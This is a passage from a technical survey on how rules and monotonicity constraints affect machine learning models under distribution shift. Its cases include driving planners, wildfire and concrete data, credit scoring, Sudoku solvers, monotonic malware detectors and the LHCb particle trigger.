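Many traffic laws depend on what happened earlier, so researchers write them in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "at least once in the last three seconds" to ordinary logic. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, use it for German motorway rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits. Their version measures how far a car is from breaking each rule:

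$$\text{distance margin} = \text{gap} - \text{required gap}, \qquad \text{speed margin} = \text{limit} - \text{speed}$$

A car 40 metres behind another when the law requires 50 has a distance margin of −10 metres. The margin for a rule of the form "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and for "A or B" it is the larger. The margin for keeping a safe distance from every car ahead is therefore the smallest of the margins for the individual cars. An engineer has to scale margins in different units, such as metres and metres per second, before comparing them.

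These margins can serve as a training penalty or a run-time check. Gressenbuch and Althoff instead use them as inputs to a network that predicts whether other drivers will break a rule. On recordings from six stretches of German motorway, this often worked better than predicting the drivers' paths and then checking those paths for violations.

The formulas can also include exceptions. Under the safe-distance rule, for example, a driver has three seconds to restore the full gap after another car cuts in. Without this exception, a careful driver would break the rule because of someone else's manoeuvre.

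### When a car has to break a rule

Suppose a van has broken down in a lane with a solid line beside it. A car behind the van can wait indefinitely, cross the line while the other lane is clear, or squeeze past and hit the van's mirror. With a hard constraint against crossing the line, the car can only wait or hit the mirror.

A weighted sum of penalties allows the car to cross, but it can also allow a collision to save time. If each second of delay adds 1 point and hitting the mirror adds 50, the planner will choose hitting the mirror over a delay of more than 50 seconds. Ranked rules, sometimes called a rulebook, prevent this. The planner compares plans by the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if there is a tie. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the planner will never choose to hit the mirror just to save time.

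The order of the lower rules still matters. If the rule against crossing the solid line ranks above making progress, the car waits for as long as the van blocks the lane. If progress ranks higher, the car crosses the line to pass the van but would also cross it to overtake a slow tractor. A better rulebook would keep the line rule above progress and add an exception for when the lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear. Ranking can also be too strict, because the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. To relax it, the engineer can treat differences below a set tolerance as ties.

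RAD uses weights but has an exception of this kind. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for leaving the normal driving area or driving against traffic. On a separate set of interPlan scenes, this raised its score from 90.2 to 93.0. The benefit depends on recognising blockages correctly, since a queue at a red light also stops a lane.

Police officers can also override traffic rules. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes scenes in which the car must follow an officer's instructions. If the officer waves traffic through a red light, a car with a hard constraint against passing red lights will block the junction.

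### What data from deployed fleets can show

Crash records from robotaxis and other deployed fleets can show how safe a whole system is on the roads and in the weather where it operates. It is hard to tell from them how much a constraint contributes, because they also reflect the sensors, maps, remote staff and the company's choice of routes, and a software update may change several of these at once.

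The clearest test would compare two versions of the software that differ only in the constraint. Suppose the unconstrained version has one serious crash per million miles and the constraint halves that rate. Each version would have to drive about 47 million miles to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that believed the constraint prevented serious crashes would have good reason not to run the test, because one version would drive those miles without it.

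Companies could log each time a run-time check changes a plan, to see whether these corrections become larger or more frequent in a new city. Engineers could then simulate the original plan to see whether it would have caused a crash, but the result would depend on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. Many corrections may also have been unnecessary, so a high number of them might mean that the check prevents many crashes, that the planner is poor or that the check is too cautious.

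## Testing whether a constraint helps outside the training distribution

Engineers can safely test a constraint on recorded data instead of removing it from cars on the road. They hide part of the record, train several models on the rest, some with the constraint and some without, and compare them on the hidden part.

### A fair test

The hidden data should cover conditions the model could meet in use but has not seen in training, such as a new region, season or operating mode. A random sample does not work because it has the same distribution as the training data. For the heater forecast, the engineer could train on hours when it was below 10 °C outside and test on the warmer ones. The engineer should choose the split before seeing any results, because with enough splits to choose from, one will make the constraint look helpful by chance.

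The engineer then trains five models of the same type and size on the same records:

| Model | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| No constraint | Baseline |
| Hard constraint | Measures the effect of guaranteed compliance |
| Penalty in the loss | Tests whether encouragement is enough |
| No constraint, and without the constrained inputs | Tests whether those inputs help at all on the hidden data |
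| Deliberately wrong constraint, such as a reversed sign | Tests whether any restriction would have helped as much |

The last model, with the reversed rule, matters because any restriction makes a network simpler, which may reduce overfitting. If the reversed rule lowers the error as much as the intended one, the improvement did not come from the engineer's knowledge. The credit-scoring benchmark mentioned earlier made this comparison on data similar to the training data, and the comparison is at least as useful on data outside the training distribution.

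The engineer should put the same effort into tuning all five models and choose settings such as the penalty weight without looking at the hidden data. The engineer should also train each model several times with different random seeds, because D'Amour and colleagues found that changing the seed altered results mainly under unfamiliar conditions. A comparison of single runs may therefore mostly reflect the choice of seed.

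The engineer should report error and violation rate separately. If the rule is that the forecast must not fall when a given input rises, the engineer can measure violations by raising that input by a realistic amount in each held-out record and counting how often the forecast falls.

### The most that a constraint can cost

The model without the constrained inputs also limits how much the constraint can reduce accuracy. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves that a sign rule can reduce accuracy by no more than discarding the inputs it covers would. Discarding inputs is usually called ablation, and the accuracy lost by doing so is the ablation gap.

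Let $H$ be the set of all functions that the model can represent, $C$ the ones that obey the rule, and $A$ the ones that ignore the constrained inputs. Write $E(\cdot)$ for the lowest error that any function in a set achieves. The proof takes three lines:

1. A function that ignores an input never falls when that input rises, so it obeys the rule. Therefore $A \subseteq C \subseteq H$.
2. The best function in a larger set is at least as good, so $E(H) \le E(C) \le E(A)$.
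3. Subtracting $E(H)$ gives $0 \le E(C) - E(H) \le E(A) - E(H)$.

The middle term is the cost of the constraint and the last is the ablation gap.

The same proof works for a reversed rule, because a function that ignores an input never rises with it either. If imposing a rule adds little error, that is therefore poor evidence that the rule is true. For example, if a model can predict a heated room's temperature almost entirely from the outdoor temperature, ignoring the heater's power adds little error. Imposing either "more heating never cools the room" or "more heating never warms the room" then adds little error too.

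The bound also covers convexity, upper limits on the size of a gain, and penalties that are zero for a flat response. It does not cover a minimum gain, such as a rule that each kilowatt of heating adds at least 0.5 degrees. A forecast that ignores the heater violates that rule, so enforcing it could worsen the forecast by more than the heater input improves it.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares the best function in each set, while training finds one that fits the training data. On unfamiliar data, a trained model with a constraint can do worse than one without the constrained inputs. For example, suppose the log for the van de Vusse reactor has one record each at feed flows of 20, 40 and 60, with concentrations of 0.908, 1.165 and 1.250 mol/l. At a flow of 200, the true concentration is 1.062. A model that ignores the flow predicts the average of the three records, 1.108,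 which is off by 0.046. A model that fits the log and is constrained never to decrease with flow must predict at least 1.250, which is off by at least 0.188.

At a flow of 120, the model without the flow input has an error of 0.111, while the constrained model's error could be as low as 0.031. A test that held out only flows up to 120 might therefore favour the constrained model, even though its rule is false. The held-out data should extend to the most extreme flows the model will have to handle.

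### The wildfire test

Kriuk measured these quantities on 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia, each labelled as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire. The models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, but the proof applies to them as well as to neural networks. Their inputs were temperature, humidity, wind, rain, latitude and longitude.

The constraint fixed the direction of each weather effect. For example, hotter weather could never lower the predicted severity. The directions came from an unconstrained model fitted to the training data, and they matched the textbook directions 88% of the time.

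About 89% of the records are wildfires, so Kriuk scored each model by its average F1 over the three classes, which gives the rare classes equal weight. A model that always predicts "wildfire" scores 0.313. The table compares a random split with splits in which the test fires came from blocks of land left out of training. A 2-degree block spans about 220 km from north to south.

| Inputs and constraint | Random split | New 2° blocks | New 10° blocks |
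|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and coordinates, unconstrained | 0.832 | 0.603 | 0.522 |
| Weather and coordinates, constrained | 0.784 | 0.585 | 0.536 |
| Coordinates only | 0.703 | 0.560 | 0.517 |
| Weather only, unconstrained | 0.736 | 0.503 | 0.441 |
| Weather only, constrained | 0.389 | 0.371 | 0.357 |

Moving to new 2° blocks reduced the unconstrained model's performance by 0.23, far more than the constraint did. On the random split, the constraint reduced performance by 0.047 when the model had coordinates and by 0.347 when it didn't. The coordinates carry much of the same information as the weather, so a model that has them loses little when the constraint limits its use of the weather. Reporting only the 0.047 drop would have made the constraint look nearly harmless.

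Without coordinates, the constrained model was not much better than always predicting "wildfire". It almost never identified a controlled burn, whereas the unconstrained weather model had an F1 of 0.60 for that class. The rule may suit these labels badly because they record the kind of fire, not its intensity. If people light controlled burns when the weather is dry enough but not too hot, a model needs to pick out a middle range, which a monotonic model cannot do.

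The unconstrained model with coordinates broke the textbook rules in about 48% of the small changes that Kriuk tried, which is close to chance. Enforcing those rules in new 2° blocks removed the violations and worsened performance by only 0.014. A high violation rate therefore doesn't imply that enforcing the rules will greatly reduce performance.

### Whether the constraint ever helped with the fires

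To estimate the noise in these scores, Kriuk listed 318 pairs of models in which one model's best version could not be worse than the other's. After training, the model expected to do at least as well scored worse in 18 pairs, by at most 0.022. Kriuk treats any smaller difference as too small to interpret, including the 0.018 and 0.014 declines in performance in new 2° blocks.

Adding the constraint to a model with the same inputs never gave a gain above this noise level. The largest gain was 0.020, with the textbook directions in new 10° blocks. But that comparison was one of the 318, so no such gain could have exceeded the noise level. The gain's 95% confidence interval, from a loss of 0.013 to a gain of 0.053, is better evidence. A different constrained model beat the unconstrained one by 0.027, but it also had the amount of sunlight as an extra input.

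The sunlight models are the closest thing in the study to a test of a deliberately wrong constraint. All of them had the weather rules, and Kriuk either left the effect of sunlight free or fixed its direction. These are the scores in new 2° blocks:

| Effect of sunlight on predicted severity | Score |
|---|---|
| Can only raise it (textbook direction) | 0.616 |
| Free | 0.613 |
| Can only lower it | 0.563 |
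| Model without sunlight | 0.585 |

Constraining the effect to the right direction improved performance very little compared with leaving it free, presumably because the model could already learn the direction from the data. Constraining it to the wrong direction reduced performance by about 0.05.

The wrong-direction model also did 0.022 worse than the model without sunlight, and Kriuk used this difference as the noise threshold. The wrong-direction model could have given sunlight no effect and done just as well. It probably learned a pattern that fitted the training blocks but failed in the new ones, as the constrained reactor model did. Part of the 0.022 may therefore be a real effect of the wrong rule rather than noise. But Kriuk used a single random seed, so the noise between training runs could also be larger than 0.022.

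### Penalties beyond the data

A constraint can greatly reduce error when it gives more information about the region missing from the training data than a sign rule does. Claes and colleagues tested their penalty, which applies to the average response, on 1,030 measurements of concrete strength. They used the rule that average strength grows with the logarithm of age, and estimated the scale of the logarithm during training. They trained on 25 to 100 samples no more than 15 days old and tested on 706 older ones.

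They applied the penalty either at the ages in the training data or at evenly spaced ages across the whole range, up to a year. When the penalty applied only at the training ages, the network predicted older concrete at best somewhat better than an unconstrained network, and did worse with few samples. When it covered the whole range, the error on older concrete was far lower, close to that of a network trained on concrete of all ages.

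A second data set, on the acidity of inland waters, gave the same result. The constraint was that average pH grows with the logarithm of alkalinity. The networks were trained on water with an alkalinity below 250 units and tested on higher values, typically up to 8,000. Applying the penalty only inside the training range produced the worst models, while applying it across the whole range again worked nearly as well as training on all the data.

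As with the four heater measurements, the data already determine the curve fairly closely inside the training range, so a penalty makes a large difference only outside it.

Claes and colleagues also tried replacing the logarithm with a square root, which rises and flattens too but has the wrong shape. This rule was no better than having no rule at ages covered by the training data, but it worked nearly as well as the logarithm on older concrete. A roughly correct rule can therefore help outside the training data even if it doesn't help within it.

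There is a limit to how rough the rule can be. If a logarithm and a square root both match a concrete's strength at 1 day and at 15 days, the square root has risen 21% further than the logarithm between day 1 and day 28, and almost three times as far by day 365. Training can reduce this mismatch by adjusting the curve's scale, and the reported errors are averaged over all the older samples, so they could hide larger errors for the oldest. The square root was also only mildly wrong. Claes and colleagues did not try a rule that made old concrete weaker, which would have tested whether the benefit depends on the knowledge being roughly right.

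Building a known formula into a model does not always make it reliable outside the training data. Claes and colleagues also tested APHYNITY, which adds a known formula to the output of an ordinary network. On older concrete, it did about as badly as the unconstrained network, even though it contained the logarithm. The network part of APHYNITY is unconstrained, so its output can cancel the formula's where there are no training data.

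Kitouni and colleagues' Lipschitz monotonic network did well on a simpler test, fitting noisy samples of a logarithm. Beyond the samples, unconstrained networks behaved unpredictably, while the monotonic ones kept rising smoothly. But a logarithm is easy to extrapolate. If the data end at $x = 10$, a straight line that continues with the curve's slope at that point gives 3.30 at $x = 20$, where the true value is 3.00. A curve that peaks just beyond the data would have been a much harder test for a monotonic network.

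### Credit scores under stress

The sequence model in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* shows how far a structural guarantee can carry over to shifted data. Its author, Yew Lee Tan, works on credit scores computed from a series of exposures, such as how much of a credit limit a borrower uses each month. The score must never fall when any exposure rises. The model carries two numbers from one time step to the next:

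$$e_t = \alpha\, e_{t-1} + g_1(x_t), \qquad m_t = \max\bigl(m_{t-1},\; g_2(x_t)\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is the exposure at time $t$, $e_t$ is a running total in which earlier exposures gradually count for less, $m_t$ is the highest level so far, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The curves $g_1$ and $g_2$ never fall, and the final score never falls when $e$ or $m$ rises. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and curves that leave their inputs unchanged, exposures of 2, 8 and 3 give $e = 7.5$ and $m = 8$. Raising the first exposure to 4 gives $e = 8$ and leaves $m$ at 8, so the score cannot fall.

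Tan first checked 128,724 pairs of series per model, on simulated data without distribution shift. The monotone models never violated the rule. Unconstrained networks violated it in 38.5–40.4% of pairs, and a penalty with a weight of 1 lowered this only to 34.5–35.6%. A heavier penalty might have lowered it further.

In a separate experiment, Tan shifted the test data in 15 ways, such as multiplying every exposure by the same factor or adding more spikes. The monotone models still had no violations, while two unconstrained networks had about 52,000 each over the whole experiment.

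Tan measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random risky borrower above a random safe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The exposures changed but the borrowers' outcomes did not, much as if everyone's debts had been converted into a weaker currency.

| Model | Ordinary data | All exposures multiplied by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone sequence model | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| Unconstrained LSTM | 0.853 | 0.800 |
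| Unconstrained simple recurrent network | 0.852 | 0.736 |
| Monotone network on fixed summaries | 0.843 | 0.843 |

The monotone sequence model lost less accuracy than the unconstrained ones, though its lead over the LSTM was small. The best model after the shift was a simple monotone network that used only summaries of each series, such as its sum and maximum. Multiplying every exposure by 8 hardly changes the order of the borrowers on any summary, so the network's ranking of them changed little. Without this network in the comparison, the sequence model would have looked like the most robust choice, which is a good reason to add a simple model that satisfies the constraint to the five in the test above.

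When only a random half of the borrowers had their exposures tripled, the monotone sequence model's accuracy fell to 0.775, and the other models did about as badly. Tripled exposures make a safe borrower look risky, and a monotone model cannot lower the score when exposures rise. A sign rule therefore gives little protection against faulty measurements that affect only some cases.

Tan also reports that the scores of monotone tree ensembles stopped changing when inputs were stressed beyond the training data. A tree sorts inputs by thresholds it learned in training. If the highest threshold is 50, exposures of 60 and 600 get the same score. This satisfies the monotonicity constraint, but a lender could no longer tell the worst cases apart.

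### When random weights drop out

A model can also stop satisfying a constraint when its weights change rather than its inputs. Engineers sometimes estimate a forecast's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which means switching off random parts of a trained network, recording the forecast, and repeating this many times. An engineer who relies on this method in unfamiliar conditions needs every one of those forecasts to satisfy the constraint.

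In a 2020 study of lake temperatures, which Tan cites, Daw and colleagues designed a neural network whose structure keeps predicted water density from decreasing with depth. This constraint still held under dropout, but constraints imposed through a penalty in the loss did not.

The difference is easy to see in a network from earlier in this account, which is monotonic even though two of its three terms pull downwards:

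$$f(p) = 3\max(0, p) - \max(0, p-2) - \max(0, p-4)$$

If dropout removes the first term, the forecast falls whenever $p$ is above 2. Training with a penalty can produce a network like this, which satisfies the rule only because its parts offset each other. In a network with non-negative weights, dropout sets some weights to zero and multiplies the others by a positive number, so none becomes negative. Tan drew 200 reduced networks from a monotone model in this way and found no violations. These results are about compliance with the rule and do not show that the forecasts became more accurate.

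### Sudoku and the case for checking every answer

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* that networks without symbolic checks will keep violating constraints under distribution shift. A symbolic check is an ordinary program that tests an answer against explicit rules. Their main evidence is from Sudoku, where each row, column and box must contain every digit once.

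SATNet, a network that learns rules from examples, solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. AKOrN, the best purely neural system, solved 89.5% of the second group by generating 4,096 candidate answers per puzzle and voting among them. Kong and colleagues count the remaining 10.5% as violations.

This is reasonable for Sudoku. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so any other completed grid breaks a rule or changes a given digit, and compliance is the same as accuracy. Sudoku is unusual in this respect, because in most of the problems covered so far, a model can obey every rule and still be wrong.

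The shift also mixes two changes, since puzzles with fewer given digits tend to be harder as well as less familiar. To separate the two, researchers would need to train the same network on puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits. If it still failed often, difficulty would explain much of the drop.

The theoretical part of the argument is weaker. Kong and colleagues cite a proof that for any computable function that a network approximates, there are inputs on which the network is wrong. The proof doesn't establish how common those inputs are, so it is compatible with a violation rate of one in a billion. They also cite GPT-5's score of 33% on a set of hard Sudoku variants, but newer models have replaced GPT-5, so the score is weak evidence of what language models can do now.

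Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system would refute their claim if its violation rate were below 1% on a benchmark of shifted puzzles fixed in advance. They exclude networks whose structure enforces the rules, and accept that structure is enough for continuous constraints such as linear limits. Tan's monotone models therefore don't contradict the claim, but they show that it should not be extended to every kind of constraint.

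The practical case for checking is much stronger, and doesn't depend on how often networks fail. Even if a network is right 99.9% of the time, the user can't tell from that figure whether a particular answer is right. Checking a Sudoku grid takes less than a microsecond. Kong and colleagues propose returning the network's answer only if it passes the check, letting the network try again if the answer fails, and calling a conventional solver if its answers keep failing. As long as the checker and solver are correct, the user never receives an invalid answer.

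This design has little point for Sudoku itself. By their own figures, the network takes about 10 milliseconds, while a conventional solver finishes the hardest puzzles in about 42 microseconds, which is over 200 times faster. The design makes more sense for problems where solving is slow but checking is quick, such as planning delivery routes with time windows. For that problem, they report that a neural method with repeated refinement cut the share of impossible routes from 38% to 0.03%.

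As with the street scenes, a check cannot correct the network's perception errors. NeurASP uses a network to read the digits from images, then passes them to a solver. Its solutions satisfied the rules in 100% of cases, given the digits the network read, but if the network misreads a digit, the solver may solve the wrong puzzle.

### Compliance, error and decisions

The studies above measure compliance or error, but users usually care about the resulting decisions. Nguyen, Deka and colleagues (2026) tested decisions directly in *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems*. Their network sets the output of solar units on a local power grid. A projection layer enforces each unit's limits, while violating a voltage or current limit only adds a penalty to the total cost.

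The researchers then randomly changed every load and every unit's available power. With changes of at least 5%, the network's decisions cost less than 1% more than those of a conventional optimisation program. With changes of at least 20%, they cost an average of 9.5% more on one grid and 15.8% more on another. On a third grid the average difference stayed below 1%, partly because the cost of the conventional program's decisions had roughly doubled.

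Most decisions were still good on the two grids where the average got worse. The median excess was only 0.21% on one and 0.06% on the other, so a minority of bad cases caused nearly all of the increase. Those cases came almost entirely from violations of the voltage limits, which were soft, while the hard limits on the units still held. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hard voltage limits might help under these shifts. They did not run an unconstrained network on the shifted data, so their test cannot show how much the projection layer contributed.

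| Study and change in conditions | Compliance | Error | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriuk: fires in new regions | Violations eliminated | No clear improvement | Not tested |
| Claes and colleagues: older concrete, more alkaline water | Average response closer to the rule | Much lower, if the penalty covered the new range | Not tested |
| Kitouni and colleagues: beyond noisy samples of a logarithm | Guaranteed | Smoother, more predictable curves | Not tested |
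| Tan: exposures multiplied by 8 | Violations eliminated | Lower than for unconstrained networks, but a simpler monotone model did better | Not tested |
| Daw and colleagues: dropout in a lake model | Survived with structure, not with a penalty | Not a test of error under shift | Not tested |
| Kong and colleagues: Sudoku with fewer given digits | Guaranteed with a correct solver | Same as compliance, if the digits are read correctly | Not tested |
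| Nguyen and colleagues: altered loads and solar power | Hard limits held, voltage violations grew | Not the aim | Mostly good, but no unconstrained comparison |

Structural constraints and solvers improved compliance every time, as they must if their assumptions hold. Error fell most where the rule described the shape of the response in the region missing from the training data, and much less where the rule specified only a sign. The earlier results on decisions are also mixed. A constraint helped greatly in the simulated house, but the benefits were less clear for the driving planners and in the ambulance test.

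To compare the decisions that each model leads to, an engineer can extend the five-model test by using each model to run a simulated controller under the hidden conditions. For the heater, the engineer would count the hours that the room is too hot or too cold. The simulator must be accurate under the hidden conditions, so the engineer should first check it against any measurements from those conditions.

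## Monotonic models in service

Simulated tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to simulate, but Microsoft, the LHCb experiment at CERN and many lenders have used monotonic models on live data. Only LHCb's models are neural networks. The others are mostly logistic regressions or ensembles of decision trees, so their results are evidence about the monotonic constraint rather than about neural networks.

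### Malware padded with harmless content

Malware detectors face a deliberate distribution shift, because attackers keep changing their files until the detector misses them. Suppose a detector flags any program that scores 4 points or more. It adds 3 points if a program rewrites the user's documents and 2 if the program adds itself to the startup list, so ransomware that does both scores 5. It also subtracts 1 point for each library the program loads that is common in harmless software. If the ransomware's author makes it load two such libraries without using them, its score drops to 3 and the detector misses it.

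In a monotonic malware detector, adding features to a file can never lower its maliciousness score, so padding does not help malware evade detection. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes one built from boosted trees. It cites an attack in which dummy features added to malicious PDF files cut a deployed detector's success from 100% to 33%.

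The guarantee helps only if attackers can easily add a feature but not easily remove it. Importing an extra library is easy, while removing one that the malware needs means finding another way to do the same job. Anyone can strip a digital signature, but few attackers can get one from a company like Microsoft, so Incer and colleagues made the absence of a trusted signature the suspicious feature. They dropped features that attackers can change in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000.

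The data covered 1.1 million programs that the scanning service VirusTotal examined between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, the researchers trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless files. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% and wrongly flagged 0.9%.

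Incer and colleagues call this 13-point gap the cost of security, but it reflects both the constraint and the loss of half the features. The test files were also malware as VirusTotal had collected it, without extra padding, so the evidence that the model resists padding is the proof, not these detection rates.

Operators can recover most of the lost detection by running both detectors and flagging a file if either one flags it. One such pair caught 73% of the malware, with false alarms on 1.1% of harmless files. Padding could still hide the 17% that only the non-monotonic detector caught, but not the 56% that the monotonic detector caught.

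The constraint did not stop performance from declining as malware changed. The table shows detectors trained on scans from before 22 March 2013 and never retrained, with false alarms in brackets.

| Test scans starting | Monotonic | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 57% (1.0%) | 68% (0.9%) |
| February 2014 | 49% (9.1%) | 58% (9.6%) |
| June 2014 | 44% (4.6%) | 47% (3.8%) |

The ordinary detector lost more ground, but was still slightly ahead after 15 months, with fewer false alarms. Both needed regular retraining.

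### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

In late 2018, Microsoft added monotonic logistic regressions to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus. A logistic regression adds up weighted features, so it is monotonic if no weight is negative. The company reports that these models catch less malware overall than its unconstrained baseline but some that the baseline misses. It therefore runs them alongside its other models and combines the results. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotonic model blocked malware that nothing else caught.

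That figure is good evidence that the model was useful in service. But Microsoft's account doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates, so the accuracy lost to the monotonic constraint is unknown. Another unconstrained model trained on different features might also have caught malware that the existing models missed.

Microsoft's experience also shows a weakness in the assumption about signatures. Some attackers impersonate registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and the ransomware LockerGoga had a valid one. Incer and colleagues accepted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones, which would exclude a newly invented company but not an established one whose signing key had been stolen. Microsoft's monotonic models don't use certificates at all, which prevents this kind of evasion but discards useful evidence that a file is harmless.

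Attackers can still remove suspicious features, for example by replacing a library with their own code or finding another way to reach the same files. Many of Incer and colleagues' features also come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. Malware can avoid showing these features by detecting the sandbox and staying inactive. Monotonicity makes evasion harder, but how much harder depends on how difficult the remaining features are to remove.

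Researchers have built neural versions too. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, started with a fully monotonic network and then relaxed the restriction to regain accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the constraint to the log of what a program does as it runs. Each new line can raise the score but never lower it, so malware cannot reduce its score with harmless actions later. A harmless program that does something unusual also keeps its higher score, which makes false alarms more likely the longer a program runs.

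### Keeping particles that nobody has seen

The LHCb experiment studies particles that contain heavy quarks, from about 30 million collision events per second. It cannot store them all, so a system called the trigger selects which to keep and permanently discards the rest. The trigger's first stage keeps about 1 million events per second and its second about 100,000.

A typical heavy particle travels about a centimetre before it decays. The trigger looks for decays that happen away from the collision point and whose products have high momentum at right angles to the beam. But the most distant decays in the training data are mostly background, such as particles striking the detector. Kitouni and colleagues found that an unconstrained network learned to reject them. This raised its score on the training data, because few known heavy particles live longer than about 10 trillionths of a second.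 But the network would also discard the longest-lived known particles and any undiscovered ones that live even longer.

Physicists cannot supply training examples of every undiscovered particle, but they can state the rule that a more distant decay is never less interesting. Kitouni and colleagues built this rule into a neural network with their Lipschitz design, which limits the network's slope and adds a linear term. In simulation, the chance of keeping a particle became nearly constant for lifetimes above a few trillionths of a second, though the network lost a few percent of the particles overall. Monotonic decision trees also removed the bias against long lifetimes, but their output changed in abrupt steps, which can complicate later measurements. The network ran four times as fast as the trees it replaced.

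In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) tested a similar network for the second stage on a simulated decay left out of training. The network kept more of the most distant decays than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. Its efficiency still dropped at extreme distances. The constraint covers the sideways momentum and one measure of how far the particles' tracks pass from the collision point, but not every input related to distance. When a particle travels very far, the unconstrained inputs can look more like background and lower the score.

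This is a realistic example of the problem that arises when unconstrained inputs depend on constrained ones. The network satisfies its constraint exactly, but real long-lived particles differ in several inputs at once.

### Measurements from the running detector

Physicists can measure the trigger's efficiency on real data by using events that it would have kept anyway because of other particles in the same collision. If 1,000 such events contain a certain decay, and the decay alone would have triggered 700 of them, the efficiency for that decay is about 70%.

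Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven efficiencies of the LHCb High-Level Trigger in Run 3*, used this method on the first stage. They found large improvements over the previous data-taking period, which ended in 2018, but attributed them to the removal of a hardware trigger that had discarded events before any software processed them. They did not compare the results with an unconstrained network. The method also requires a decay that physicists can recognise, so it cannot measure the efficiency for unknown particles, which were a main reason for the constraint.

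A steady output rate would not show that the network is robust either. *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill, 2025) describes software that resets the selection thresholds whenever conditions change, to keep the first stage's output near its limit of 1 million events per second. The network's scores could therefore drift while the output rate stayed the same.

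LHCb has since added networks that identify muons and electrons. They have a Lipschitz bound but no reported monotonicity constraint. Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, report that these networks have run stably in the live trigger, but their performance figures come from simulation. They compared the networks with otherwise identical ones whose bounds were too loose to matter:

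| Simulated condition | With bound | Effectively without bound |
|---|---|---|
| Muons, two detector stations each shifted 20 mm in opposite directions | 83% kept | 75% kept |
| Electrons, energy deposits 30% wider | 81% kept | 76% kept |

Under normal conditions the two kinds of network performed identically, and small distortions barely affected either. The researchers do not expect shifts as large as 20 mm during data taking. The bound therefore protects against a severe fault without reducing normal performance, but this test gives little reason to think that it improves performance day to day.

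### Credit scores that move the right way

If paying off a debt made a customer's credit score worse, the lender would struggle to justify the score to the customer or a regulator. Bank supervisors expect risk models to be conceptually sound and explainable, and European data protection law requires firms to give meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Neither legally requires a model to be monotonic in every input. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* describes that strict form as a commitment the lender chooses to make.

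*What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, the December 2025 benchmark, measures how much accuracy models lose under monotonic constraints. Its author, Petr Koklev, trained boosted trees with and without the constraints on five public data sets, using three software libraries. The main measure was ranking accuracy, as in Tan's tests of credit scores. The constraints lowered it by at most 2.9%, and in one case the constrained model did slightly better, though the difference was within the noise.

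The table gives the relative loss of ranking accuracy with one library, XGBoost, for the intended rules and for the reversed ones mentioned earlier:

| Data set | Inputs with a rule | Loss with intended rules | Loss with reversed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | About 4% |
| German consumer credit | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
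| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club loans | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 8.6% |

For the two largest data sets, at the bottom of the list, the intended rules barely reduced performance, while the reversed rules reduced it a great deal. This is strong evidence that the intended rules match how those borrowers behaved. The German test set had only 300 borrowers, too few to tell whether either drop was due to chance.

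The Polish result deserves more suspicion. Koklev attributes the large drop in performance to having many rules for a modest number of companies, but some of the 41 rules may also be wrong. Reversing the rules caused a surprisingly small further drop, perhaps because financial ratios overlap so much that the 23 unconstrained inputs carry similar information. The intended rules also raised the squared error of the predicted probabilities by about 13%, which matters to banks that use such probabilities to calculate how much capital to hold.

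Only the Lending Club test tried models on later data, training them on loans from 2007 to 2015 and testing them on loans from 2017 and 2018. The intended rules lowered ranking accuracy by at most 0.1% with any of the libraries, but did not noticeably improve it either. The test years did not include a recession, which would have been a harder test.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* questions whether comparing monotonic models with unconstrained ones is useful to lenders. Many lenders already feed monotonic summaries of a borrower's history, such as the highest recent balance, into monotonic trees, so the whole system is monotonic. A lender that would reject any non-monotonic model needs to know which monotonic model is best. That is reasonable for choosing a product, but testing whether the constraint makes scores more reliable still requires an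 unconstrained model.

### Where the comparison is missing

Long service shows that a monotonic model is fast, stable and useful enough for its operators to keep, but not how an unconstrained model would have performed in its place. Microsoft ran an unconstrained baseline alongside its monotonic model but published no rates for either. LHCb made its direct comparisons in simulation, and the polymer plants and the student office in Syracuse reported no live trial of an unconstrained model.

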